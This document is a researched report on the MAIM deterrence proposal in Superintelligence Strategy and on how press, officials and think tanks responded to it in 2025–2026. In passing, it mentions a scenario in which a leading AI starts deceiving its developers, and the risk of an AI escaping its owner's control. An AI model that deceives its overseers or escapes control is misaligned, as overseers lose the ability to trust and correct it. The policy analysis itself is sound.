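# Mutual assured AI malfunction in policy discussion, 2025–2026

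## What mutual assured AI malfunction proposes, and how its influence can be traced

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which any state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the term in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that the prospect of sabotage could keep great powers from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models.

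MAIM is the deterrence part of a larger plan. Deterrence means keeping another party from acting by making it expect that the act will fail or do it more harm than good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the other parts are nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists) and competitiveness (steps such as making AI chips domestically and bringing AI into the armed forces). The division matters for tracing the paper's influence because MAIM was a new name for a fairly new idea, while much of the nonproliferation part was already familiar to people who worked on chip policy.

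### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues see two possible results if one state builds superintelligence before anyone else. The state may lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, including the builder. Or it may keep control and hold a power that its rivals cannot match. At the extreme, it would gain what the authors call a strategic monopoly, complete dominance over all other states. Rivals are in danger either way, so they do not need to know which result is coming.

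The case where the builder keeps control is harder to argue. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, and a country that can destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate, however advanced the enemy's AI is. Hendrycks (2025), in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a post announcing the paper, conceded that a strategic monopoly probably requires some way around nuclear deterrence and called this "a high bar". The post argues that superintelligence might produce "superweapons", technical advances that would put a rival's nuclear forces in doubt. A government that thinks such weapons are impossible has less reason to fear a rival's success, but it would still have to worry about a rival losing control.

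If the danger is real, the rivals have a motive to disable the project, and they must do so before it is complete. Hendrycks thinks they also have the means. The large data centres where companies train AI models are easy to detect and target. Many researchers at American laboratories have backgrounds and family in rival countries. Protecting a project against a determined superpower would take so much time and money that the United States would lose ground in AI. A state that foresees this has reason not to begin the project, which would make sabotage unnecessary.

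A reader commented on the post that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that dozens of major data-centre sites are spread across several companies. If that is right, hacking alone would delay a project but not stop it, and the threat would have to rely on harsher measures.

Hendrycks and colleagues do include harsher measures. They describe an escalation ladder, an ordered series of steps that a state might take against a rival's AI project. In general terms it has five rungs:

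1. Spying on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which the attacker hopes to conceal or deny.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they expect states to resort to wider hostilities only in dire circumstances.

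### The nuclear comparison

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Even after a surprise attack, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have had enough nuclear weapons left to destroy the other, so neither could strike first without being destroyed in return.

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals act against an AI project before its owner has gained dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published that September, stresses this difference. MAD deters because no gain could be worth the destruction that would follow, while MAIM deters mostly because a state would spend enormous sums and end up without a superintelligence. A government under MAD also has a fairly clear signal to respond to, since a large missile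 attack is hard to mistake for something else. Under MAIM it has to judge, largely from intelligence reports, whether a rival's computing project has come too close to superintelligence.

### Forecast and advice

*Superintelligence Strategy* both forecasts how states will behave and advises them on what to do. The forecast is that MAIM is already the default condition among the AI powers, and that it needs no treaty, only governments that understand their position. The paper's wording is more confident in some places than in others. One heading reads "MAIM Is the Default", but the executive summary describes states as "already approaching" such a dynamic and calls it "potentially stable".

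Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff must be maintained. They want governments to make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that a rival does not mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They want companies to build data centres far from cities because an attack on a remote site is less likely to grow into a broader conflict. They also want states to let each other inspect their AI projects. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could do some of the inspections by reading a project's code and reporting only whether it complies, which would give away few secrets.

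*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for governments to know where the most advanced AI chips are, monitor shipments and stop smuggling. These measures belong to the nonproliferation part of the plan. Hendrycks distinguishes denying chips to terrorists from denying them to powerful states, and writes that the paper concentrates on rogue states and non-state actors. On this view, superpowers can deter one another, but terrorists cannot be relied on to respond to threats.

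Hendrycks also advises AI companies to prioritize security against terrorists and disloyal employees over security against superpowers. He says superpower-proof security is extremely hard to achieve and arguably much less crucial. This advice suits MAIM, which would stop working if a project became too well defended to disable.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny, in a list of questions and answers, that they are advocating attacks, but the paper's forecast of sabotage is hard to separate from its advice. The reader who promoted Hendrycks's post to the curated list of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, admired its candour but complained that it kept presenting things the writers wanted as things bound to happen, like a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint has some force, because if officials in Washington and Beijing come to believe that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance,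 they will prepare to do it themselves, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. A later writer can also accept the forecast and reject the advice. A strategist might agree that rivals would attack and conclude that the United States should harden its data centres, which is close to the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

The authors offer their plan in place of three others:

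- No restraint. Governments would leave AI developers, chips and models alone for the sake of faster innovation. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments already see AI as a means to military dominance, and that trying to keep them out will not change this.
- A voluntary moratorium. Developers or states would agree to stop, either at once or when AI reaches some dangerous ability. The authors object that armed forces want exactly those abilities, and that without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.
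- A single project seeking monopoly, often under the name of an AI Manhattan Project. Here the objection is the MAIM argument itself, applied to American policy: rivals would see the project coming and sabotage it.

### Three tests of influence

Other people had proposed parts of this idea before March 2025, and some arrived at them independently afterwards. Resemblance alone is therefore weak evidence that the paper influenced a later report, bill or speech. The kind of resemblance matters, and three tests help to sort the cases.

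A source passes the naming test if its author mentions MAIM or cites *Superintelligence Strategy*. This is the firmest evidence available from a text, but it shows only that the author knew of the proposal. Critics also name it, and some authors will cite it once in a footnote and never use it.

An author meets the test of shared reasoning by arguing, with or without naming MAIM, that a bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage and is therefore unsafe. A general remark that AI competition is dangerous is not enough, because people have said the same about almost every military technology.

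Even a full pass does not show that the reasoning came from Hendrycks and colleagues, because *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) made a similar argument three months before their paper. It started from the assumptions of those who wanted to race and concluded against racing. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and well informed, then rivals will see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres and chip factories before it is finished, judging a limited war to be a better risk than permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman accept that this might not happen if the rivals do not grasp what is at stake, believe they can win the race themselves, or do not know about the project, though they think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required.

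So far this is very close to MAIM, but the conclusion differs. Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence and to verify compliance, because each side would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the other. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the threat of sabotage, which they think states can use to make each other accept inspections. A later author who warns that a race invites attack could have taken the idea from either paper, or from neither. The two papers are not wholly independent, since Hendrycks and colleagues thank Katzke for contributing to their draft.

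A source passes the test of shared measure if its author recommends a step that *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends. This is stronger evidence of influence when the author would have been less likely to recommend the step had the paper never existed. A call to track AI chips is weak evidence, because many people want this for many different reasons. A proposal to put data centres in remote places so that a foreign attack on them would be less likely to start a wider war would be much stronger evidence, because few other arguments lead to that proposal.

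Hendrycks and colleagues posted the first version of their expert text on 7 March 2025 and a revision on 14 April. Work that others completed before 7 March cannot have been influenced by the published paper, although those who did the earlier work may have seen a draft or talked to Hendrycks and his colleagues.

### A worked example: tracking chips

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025), the plan calls on the Commerce Department and two White House bodies to work with industry on "new and existing location verification features" to make sure that advanced AI chips are not in "countries of concern".

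The White House plan and Hendrycks and colleagues both recommend location checks on chips, so the plan passes the test of shared measure. However, the plan's recommendation does not mention MAIM or the paper, and its reasoning is different. The checks are meant to enforce export controls, and the recommendation does not suggest that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. The plan opens by saying that America is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Dominance in AI may mean something milder than sole control of superintelligence, but an author persuaded by MAIM would be unlikely to have opened the plan this way.

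The remaining match is weak evidence of influence, because the measure is older than the paper and an official looking for ways to locate chips in the summer of 2025 could have found them in several places. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the measure in some detail in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. In the method it favours, a chip exchanges short messages with servers in known places, and because signals take time to travel, the delay before a reply limits how far away the chip can be. The result is accurate only to between about 10 and 1,000 kilometres, but that is enough to help catch smugglers. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It credited two papers from 2023 with the idea of a central chip registry. In December 2024 another Washington think tank,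 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published a working paper on the same problem, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite 2024 work on chip mechanisms by RAND, a US research organisation.

The purposes do not match well either. The White House wants to keep chips out of rival countries, while Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

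### Reporting an absence

Many relevant documents contain no trace of MAIM. Such a finding is only as reliable as the search behind it, so readers need to know which document and which words the search covered.

Jim Mitre of RAND's testimony to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March 2025, the same month as the paper, shows why. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned that nations racing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above human level across many tasks, might misjudge one another, and that this could lead to "preemptive strategies". The written testimony fails the test of naming because it does not contain the words "MAIM", "malfunction", "superintelligence" or "sabotage", or the names Hendrycks, Schmidt or Wang. It comes close to passing the test of shared reasoning,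 but Mitre never argues that rivals would disable an AI project or that a bid for dominance is unsafe for that reason. The date would also rule out influence from the published paper, because Mitre drew the testimony from a report that RAND had published in February.

Search results can depend on both the search term and what the document covers. Hendrycks and Khoja write "mutual assured" in their text and "mutually assured" in their subtitle, so a search for either phrase alone can miss real mentions, and "malfunction" is the safer search term. Mitre's written statement is complete, but searching it cannot reveal what Mitre and the senators said aloud at the hearing.

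## Press coverage and the weight of Eric Schmidt's name

News coverage of MAIM began on 5 March 2025, the day of its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's list of its press coverage. The authors posted their expert text two days later, so 5 March is the better starting date for any influence the published proposal had. Most of the articles easily pass the naming test because the paper was their subject. They differ in which part of the paper they emphasize and which of its three authors they credit.

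### The headlines

TechCrunch ran the headline "Eric Schmidt argues against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'" on the first day. A day later, Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025) took the same angle and explained MAIM only towards the end. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) referred to Schmidt "and two AI industry bosses", though Hendrycks, one of the two, runs a nonprofit.

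A former head of Google arguing against a Manhattan Project for AI was an easier story for editors to tell than a theory of deterrence. In November 2024 a congressional commission had proposed a government effort to build superhuman AI, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme, and Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, had just said that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project".

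Other outlets led with the sabotage. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* put the term in its headline, but its writer called the work "the Schmidt and Wang paper" and never mentioned Hendrycks. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, said that foreign nations might blow up data centres. Its headline featured the advice to build them in remote places, one of the paper's most distinctive recommendations, and its readers include the people who choose sites for data centres. McKay, in *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, was unusual among the trade writers in naming Hendrycks first.

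Hendrycks also appeared first in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, whose reporter interviewed nobody else. He was blunter there than in the paper, saying that the United States should deter rivals by building up its capacity to hack data centres. The authors deny advocating attacks, and threatening an attack is different from carrying one out, but a government that followed this advice would be building the means to attack.

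The most favorable early newspaper coverage was an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye. Laye credited the idea to Schmidt throughout, writing of "the Schmidt paper and his MAIM doctrine". He had never fully believed in the comparison with nuclear weapons and thought the United States could lead with China close behind, but he wanted policymakers to take MAIM seriously as a basis for future international agreements.

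### The interviews

Most headlines led with Schmidt's name, but Hendrycks gave the interviews. He appeared on the technology podcast No Priors on 5 March. Later that month, The Washington Times (2025) based a story on his appearance on its podcast and described his co-authors as "other prominent AI researchers".

The fullest of the interviews is *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast that the national security publication Lawfare released on 20 March. Its host, Kevin Frazier, suggested that an AI with superhuman skill at hacking or at making biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM. Hendrycks disagreed about biological weapons, which he thinks appeal mostly to terrorists and weak states, so superpowers have reason to cooperate to stop them spreading. He thinks a superpower is more likely to sabotage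 a rival's AI if that AI could find the superpower's nuclear submarines or design an effective missile shield, since either would remove the superpower's ability to retaliate.

Hendrycks was also more cautious on air than in the paper about claiming that MAIM is already the default. He told Frazier that he was "describing where the world might be at later" and did not claim that China was already thinking this way.

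The writer Robert Wright gave the most searching response. He recorded a conversation with Hendrycks for release on launch day. In the accompanying newsletter post, *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, he takes seriously the prospect that a country falling behind would resort to sabotage or worse, but he doubts that this would keep the peace. Each side would have to judge when the other feels threatened, and Wright thinks the United States has historically been very bad at that.

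Wright's example is American limits on chip exports. He says all three authors support these limits, which China may find more threatening than Washington realises. The most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan. While China could buy them, it had a reason not to start a war that might wreck the factories, and the limits weaken that reason. Wright adds that if the United States drew close to artificial general intelligence and seemed clearly ahead of China, the logic of MAIM suggests that disabling the factories could become a Chinese aim in itself.

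Hendrycks sees some of the same danger. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that leaving China with no chips "might incentivize the Taiwan invasion eventually", and he concludes that controls should aim mainly at terrorists and rogue states. Wright shares much of the reasoning behind MAIM but rejects the hope its authors base on it, and he concludes that the two governments urgently need to talk and agree on rules.

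### The authors' own article

Hendrycks and Schmidt, without Wang, made their case directly in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published on 6 March. They ask readers to imagine that Beijing is about to reach superintelligence first. They argue that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly to an American lead. They expect MAIM to "become the default regime" as governments recognise this, which again places the standoff in the future.

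The Time article advises Washington to expand its ability to mount cyberattacks and to watch rival AI programmes more closely. It does not mention the proposal for an American Manhattan Project, although TechCrunch and Fortune had focused entirely on it. A reader who knew only the Time article could take MAIM for a plan to hold China back, and might miss how much it was also a warning to the United States. Time's print edition carried a shortened version, *A COLD WAR MODEL FOR AI* (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025).

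### Officials in the coverage

| Source | Name that leads | Subject of the headline | Officials quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan, Fortune | Schmidt | Case against a Manhattan Project | Energy secretary, on the AI race |
| Semafor | Schmidt | Case against a Manhattan Project | Energy secretary, on the AI race |
| Gizmodo | Schmidt | MAIM | None |
| Washington Examiner | Schmidt | MAIM and a new cold war | Robert McNamara, on nuclear weapons |
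| Daily Caller News Foundation | Hendrycks | A new Cold War | None |
| Frazier and colleagues, Lawfare | Hendrycks | National security and superintelligence | None |
| Wright, Nonzero | Hendrycks | MAIM | None |
| Time | Hendrycks and Schmidt | Risk of superintelligence | President Trump, on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 |

No official in any of these pieces comments on the paper. The only evidence of how it was received inside government comes from Hendrycks, who told Frazier that the reception had been good in the "national security establishment" among people interested in AI. He had spent part of the previous week explaining the paper in Washington, including in the Eisenhower building, where many White House staff work. His account is weak evidence, because he named nobody, he co-wrote the paper, and the people he met may just have been polite.

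By his own account, he expected AI to become urgent quite suddenly, perhaps within months, and wanted a well-understood strategy to be "lying around" when officials went looking for one. He did not expect governments to adopt MAIM straight away. If his account is accurate, a lack of endorsements in March 2025 is weak evidence that the launch failed.

### Whose idea it was

Hendrycks appears to have invented MAIM, although the Washington Examiner gave the impression that Schmidt had, and Gizmodo that Schmidt and Wang had. Hendrycks is the paper's first author, wrote the post announcing it, and told Frazier in the first person why he had used the acronym. He and Khoja also wrote the reply to critics that September, which neither Schmidt nor Wang signed.

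Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, writes that Schmidt had already introduced the scenario and its doctrine in *The Age of AI*, his 2021 book with Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own wording, "We introduce the concept", or with what Schmidt said about the book at an event of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. According to Jaworek, who directs the organisation's nuclear policy programme, Schmidt was alarmed that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward". He would hardly have said this if he had published such a theory in 2021.

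Schmidt had been working on related questions. Schmidt (2022) warned that military AI might undermine the premises of nuclear deterrence. At the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he proposed a "no-surprise" treaty barring states from testing powerful systems in secret, because a secret test "could be detected and trigger a reaction". MAIM relies partly on the same reasoning but adds sabotage. Schmidt probably contributed more than his name, but the published doctrine looks like Hendrycks's work.

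### What Schmidt brought

Schmidt was well known in Washington for more than his work at Google. From 2018 to 2021 he led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal advisory body. He then co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that grew out of the commission, and he remains its chair and main funder. Its president, Ylli Bajraktari, was chief of staff to H.R. McMaster when McMaster was national security adviser.

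Schmidt is hard to dismiss as hostile to AI or soft on China. When Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, he opposed it "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. A warning against racing for superintelligence carries more weight from someone with that record than from the head of a safety nonprofit.

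The same record makes Schmidt's commitment to the warning harder to judge. Between the November 2024 election and the January inauguration, SCSP, the organisation he chairs, sent the incoming administration its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. The memo recommended "moonshot" programmes for artificial general intelligence, "modeled on past successful efforts like the Manhattan Project". Within about four months, Schmidt had put his name to a paper arguing that a Manhattan Project would provoke rivals. The two positions are not flatly contradictory, since a large research programme need not be a bid for sole control, but the memo's stated objective was American domination.

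In June 2025 Schmidt set out the argument in his keynote at SCSP's AI+ Expo, a free event in Washington that drew thousands of officials, officers, technology executives and students. Goldman attributes the doctrine there to Schmidt and not to SCSP.

### Schmidt's statements from mid-2025

Schmidt was still making the argument to large audiences three months after publication. At the Expo, he described a rival about six months behind the United States. In most contests that gap would be fairly stable, but if AI progress accelerates sharply beyond a certain point, the rival can never catch up and would have to consider bombing the leader's data centres. He had given a similar warning in a widely publicised TED talk the month before.

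The emphasis later moved to electricity. In July 2025, Smith (2025) reported Schmidt saying that superintelligence "is coming fast" and that the country must plan for the energy to run it. By January 2026, when Fortune (2026) profiled him, he was chairman of Bolt, which he had co-founded to build data centres with their own power supply. He called energy the biggest bottleneck facing AI and said the country needed to "keep America competitive".

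The change is clearest in a long conversation at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in March 2026. Schmidt answered questions about superintelligence, China, safety and what governments should do, but did not mention MAIM, deterrence or sabotage. "I want to win the AI race," he said, and he wanted the country to do "whatever it takes". He added that he was not suggesting "slowing anything down".

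Schmidt described the belief, common in San Francisco, that AI would begin to improve itself and reach superintelligence within two to three years, though he thought the science was not there yet. He did not repeat the conclusion that he and his co-authors had drawn from that prospect in 2025. He called AI progress "not stoppable or controllable by any government". He was talking about the whole field, and MAIM concerns individual projects, but the theory does depend on governments being able to stop those projects. The previous June he had told an audience that a rival might bomb data centres. This time he described new ones as about half a mile long and discussed how to cool and pay for them.

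Asked about safety, Schmidt said it might take a tragedy, hopefully a small one, to get American and Chinese leaders to negotiate. He stressed that this was a prediction, not a wish. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the standing threat of sabotage to restrain both countries before any disaster.

Wanting to win is consistent with the paper, which has a whole part on competitiveness. Hendrycks told Frazier that states could keep competing in robotics, chips and drones as long as none of them tried to be first to superintelligence. Schmidt's worries in 2026 about Chinese robots fit that scheme, but "whatever it takes" leaves out the exception for superintelligence, which made the strategy distinctive. A single conference appearance cannot prove that he has dropped the idea, and an audience gathered to hear about abundance may not have wanted to hear about air strikes, but he had several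 natural openings to raise it.

### Wang

Wang did less to promote MAIM publicly. He signed neither the Time article nor the September reply. In June 2025 he stepped down as chief executive of Scale AI to lead Meta's work on superintelligence.

Wang's new post at Meta looks strange for a co-author of this paper. But the paper is about states, and Hendrycks never asked companies to hold back. He told Frazier that he assumed they would go as fast as they could, and that competition and the need to raise money left their conduct "roughly predetermined". On that view, one executive's choice of employer changes very little. However, a rival government might not care whether an American superintelligence belonged to Washington or to Meta. If Beijing expected the US government to take control of such a system, or to benefit from it, the paper's reasoning would make Wang's project a possible target.

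### Business interests

Gizmodo's writer accused Schmidt and Wang of a conflict of interest. Schmidt had a company, White Stork, developing autonomous drones, and Wang's company, Scale AI, had signed a contract that same week to build AI agents for military planning. The writer argued that both men were "selling a vision of the world and their solutions", in which AI is powerful and dangerous, so governments should buy it from responsible people like them. The article includes no reply from either man. At the end, the writer conceded that sabotaging AI projects "might be a good thing".

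The charge is stronger against the competitiveness part of the paper than against MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want armed forces to adopt drones faster, which would benefit a drone maker. At the Expo, Schmidt described an ideal military built around swarms of drones and said he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to the industry. It is less clear how he would profit from a standoff that kept every country from building superintelligence.

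Schmidt's later investments give him interests that conflict with MAIM. Fortune reported that he became chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket maker, in March 2025, the month the paper came out, and that Bolt followed some months later. Owners of data centres gain from a race that needs ever more computing, and their data centres would be targets if states sabotaged each other's AI projects. This gives Schmidt a financial reason to talk about energy rather than deterrence, though he may simply have come to think energy is the more pressing problem. He is open about these interests. At the Abundance Summit, he explained his support for data centres in space by saying that he was part owner of a rocket company. He described his motives more generally to Fortune, saying that "we have a responsibility to shape" AI.

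### Attention and commitment

Schmidt's name very probably brought the paper attention that it would not otherwise have had. *The Manhattan Trap* had made a similar argument three months earlier, but it had no famous author. When Laye discussed it in the Washington Examiner, it was to support a piece about Schmidt. The comparison is rough, since MAIM also had a memorable acronym, which Laye admired, and an article by its authors in a major magazine. Hendrycks also had his own press contacts. The Center for AI Safety's list includes several items about him from 2024, so the podcasts might have invited him without Schmidt.

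Schmidt drew attention to the idea but promoted it for only about three months. He then mostly talked about other things, while Hendrycks continued to argue for it with a different co-author. In March 2025, a Gizmodo writer predicted that Schmidt's warnings would have little effect on an administration determined to dominate AI. A year later, Schmidt's remarks were closer to the administration's position than to the paper's.

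The press did not use the term consistently. Laye's headline dropped "AI", and by June Goldman was writing "Mutual AI Malfunction", without "assured". Evidence from 2026 is thinner, but it suggests that general news outlets were mentioning MAIM less, even as war between the United States and China over AI became a more pressing subject. In September 2026 the Intercept published *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a long article in which Biddle (2026) contrasted a danger that had already "flared up between nuclear powers" with the "imaginary doomsday scenarios" that, in his view, were distracting the technology industry.

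## Endorsements, assessments and silence among think tanks

Think tanks were still discussing MAIM in 2026, when the general press had largely moved on. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early that year, Michael Mazarr called it probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger that a race to superintelligence could end in war. Mazarr, who wrote for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), had criticised the idea from the start, so he had no motive to exaggerate its prominence. But the clearest endorsement came from an organisation with close ties to MAIM's lead author, and most outside analysts who assessed the idea doubted it would work.

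### Endorsements

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* consists mostly of praise from the fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, who called the recommendations bolder, smarter and easier to carry out than any earlier plan for AI and national security and urged policymakers to act on them. The fund is the sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and Krovi described the paper as the Center's own, so his praise is not evidence of wider support for the strategy.

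The fund's summary is also slightly milder than the original. In the paper, a bid for AI dominance is met with sabotage, which the fund changed to "the threat of preventive sabotage". Krovi added that the strategy would "ensure U.S. leadership". An organisation trying to win over American officials had reason to prefer this wording, though the first change may only be shorthand.

Support from someone with no stake in the paper would count for more. Laye's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner is fairly close to that, but he wrote it in a personal capacity and had reservations about the nuclear comparison.

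James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, publicised the idea without endorsing or criticising it. He interviewed Hendrycks for his podcast, then briefly described MAIM in his newsletter of 23 May, *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, in a parenthesis that pointed readers to the interview (Pethokoukis, 2025). Most of the newsletter dealt with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which Americans must decide whether to slow down after their best AI starts deceiving them. Vice President JD Vance had just told a New York Times columnist that he had read the scenario.

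Pethokoukis opposed a pause and wanted American companies to "keep pushing forward", with faster permits for data centres and nuclear reactors. He thought economic and security pressures would make a slowdown hard to achieve, so he wanted the AI powers to start talking at once about what each expected from AGI and how each might respond. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly ask governments to make the escalation ladder known in advance, but Pethokoukis's argument did not rely on the threat of sabotage.

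His Cold War history also raises a difficulty for MAIM, although he did not use it that way. He cited work by his AEI colleague Kyle Balzer on the strategist James Schlesinger, who faulted American analysts for assuming that Soviet planners thought as they did. The analysts expected a huge Soviet force of long-range missiles and bombers, but the Soviets, who remembered the German invasion of 1941, had put more effort into shorter-range weapons for a war in Europe. MAIM's forecast similarly depends on Chinese leaders seeing an American lead in AI as an American strategist would in their place.

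### RAND's first objections

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded within eight days of the paper's release with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary dated 13 March. They welcomed the paper but doubted that MAIM would be stable. Mazarr restated their case the following year, beginning with credibility. He wrote that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

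Hendrycks had argued that large data centres are easy to find and attack. He and Mazarr could both be right, because they are describing different tasks. A single successful attack might ruin one training run, but stopping a government determined to rebuild its project elsewhere could take a long campaign. Mazarr's case is more relevant because deterrence has to work against such a government.

The RAND authors also doubted that any government would know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, especially with no obvious point at which to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* addressed the same difficulty in August 2025. Another objection was that the threat of attack could make a state hurry towards superintelligence instead of deterring it, because a state that got there before the attack might be able to block it.

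They worried most that MAIM would make war more likely. They thought it would likely produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and a misreading could set off an attack.

This worry is hard to reconcile with the first objection, because it is not obvious why a threat that neither country can carry out should put both on a hair trigger. Both points can hold if leaders overestimate what sabotage can achieve, or if they try a limited attack that fails to stop the project and still brings retaliation. Either is plausible, but the RAND case then depends on governments making mistakes as well as on the balance of forces.

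### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) built on the RAND commentary. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, set out seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and looked for each of them in MAIM. They judged four to be missing:

- a clear line that the other side must not cross
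- a clear view of the danger as it approaches
- certainty about who is responsible for an attack
- a shared understanding of how the standoff works

They were unsure about the other three. A state's means of retaliating might not survive a first attack, retaliation might not succeed, and an advanced AI might escape its owner's control in a way that a warhead cannot.

They also pointed out that a threat of retaliation could deter the sabotage. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who took that seriously might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

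Wildeford and Delaney supported the paper's nonproliferation and competitiveness parts, which matched advice IAPS had already given the US government, and they thought it valuable to work through the problem early. On deterrence, they asked for more research and sketched an alternative in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation against any sabotage, harden its AI projects and hide their progress. They admitted this was risky but did not think it clearly riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. It would also let the United States keep the option of seeking dominance, which they thought Washington might not want to give up.

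Replying to the article, one commenter, writing as one of the paper's authors, said that states could draw a line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems, since this would probably take months and rivals could notice and disrupt it. Another commenter defended the argument but conceded that the paper "could have been clearer" about whether MAIM was a description or a recommendation.

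Wildeford and Delaney noted that China was only about six months behind and might stay close, in which case no state would gain the power to dominate. In a more formal reply in September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without human involvement. If progress speeds up enough, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. Much of the disagreement between MAIM's proponents and the think tanks is about whether progress will speed up that much.

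### Delaney's 25 percent

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025), published on 9 December 2025, gave numerical estimates for the forecast. IAPS published the article on its website, but the opinions were Delaney's own. He also reviewed the arguments of critics at RAND, IAPS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who were not speaking for their employers either.

Delaney imagines the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, though he thinks Russia might have the stronger motive because it has less chance of competing. He breaks the forecast into three conditions and gives each a probability:

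- **0.7** that Beijing expects an American superintelligence without a comparable rival to end either Communist Party rule or China's position as a great power. He thinks Chinese intelligence will follow American progress closely, but that senior officials may find predictions of total dominance far-fetched.
- **0.6** that China, if it expects this, carries out sabotage that costs the American effort half a year or more. He finds the strategic case strong, and the mental and bureaucratic barriers to acting on it high.
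- **0.6** that Washington, if the first two conditions hold, gives way for fear of a world war.

The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney treats the conditions as roughly independent, but the calculation does not depend on that assumption, because the second probability is conditional on the first condition being met and the third is conditional on the first two being met.

The same figures also give probabilities for the ways in which the forecast could fail, which Delaney does not work out:

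| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not sabotage the project effectively | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China sabotages it effectively and the United States refuses to give way | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | about 17% |
| China sabotages it effectively and the United States gives way | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | about 25% |

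The 17% is the most alarming figure because it covers the cases in which two nuclear powers are already in conflict and neither has yielded. These estimates imply that effective sabotage has a 40% chance of leading to that outcome. A reader who saw only the headline estimate might wrongly assume that China left American AI alone in all of the other 75% of futures.

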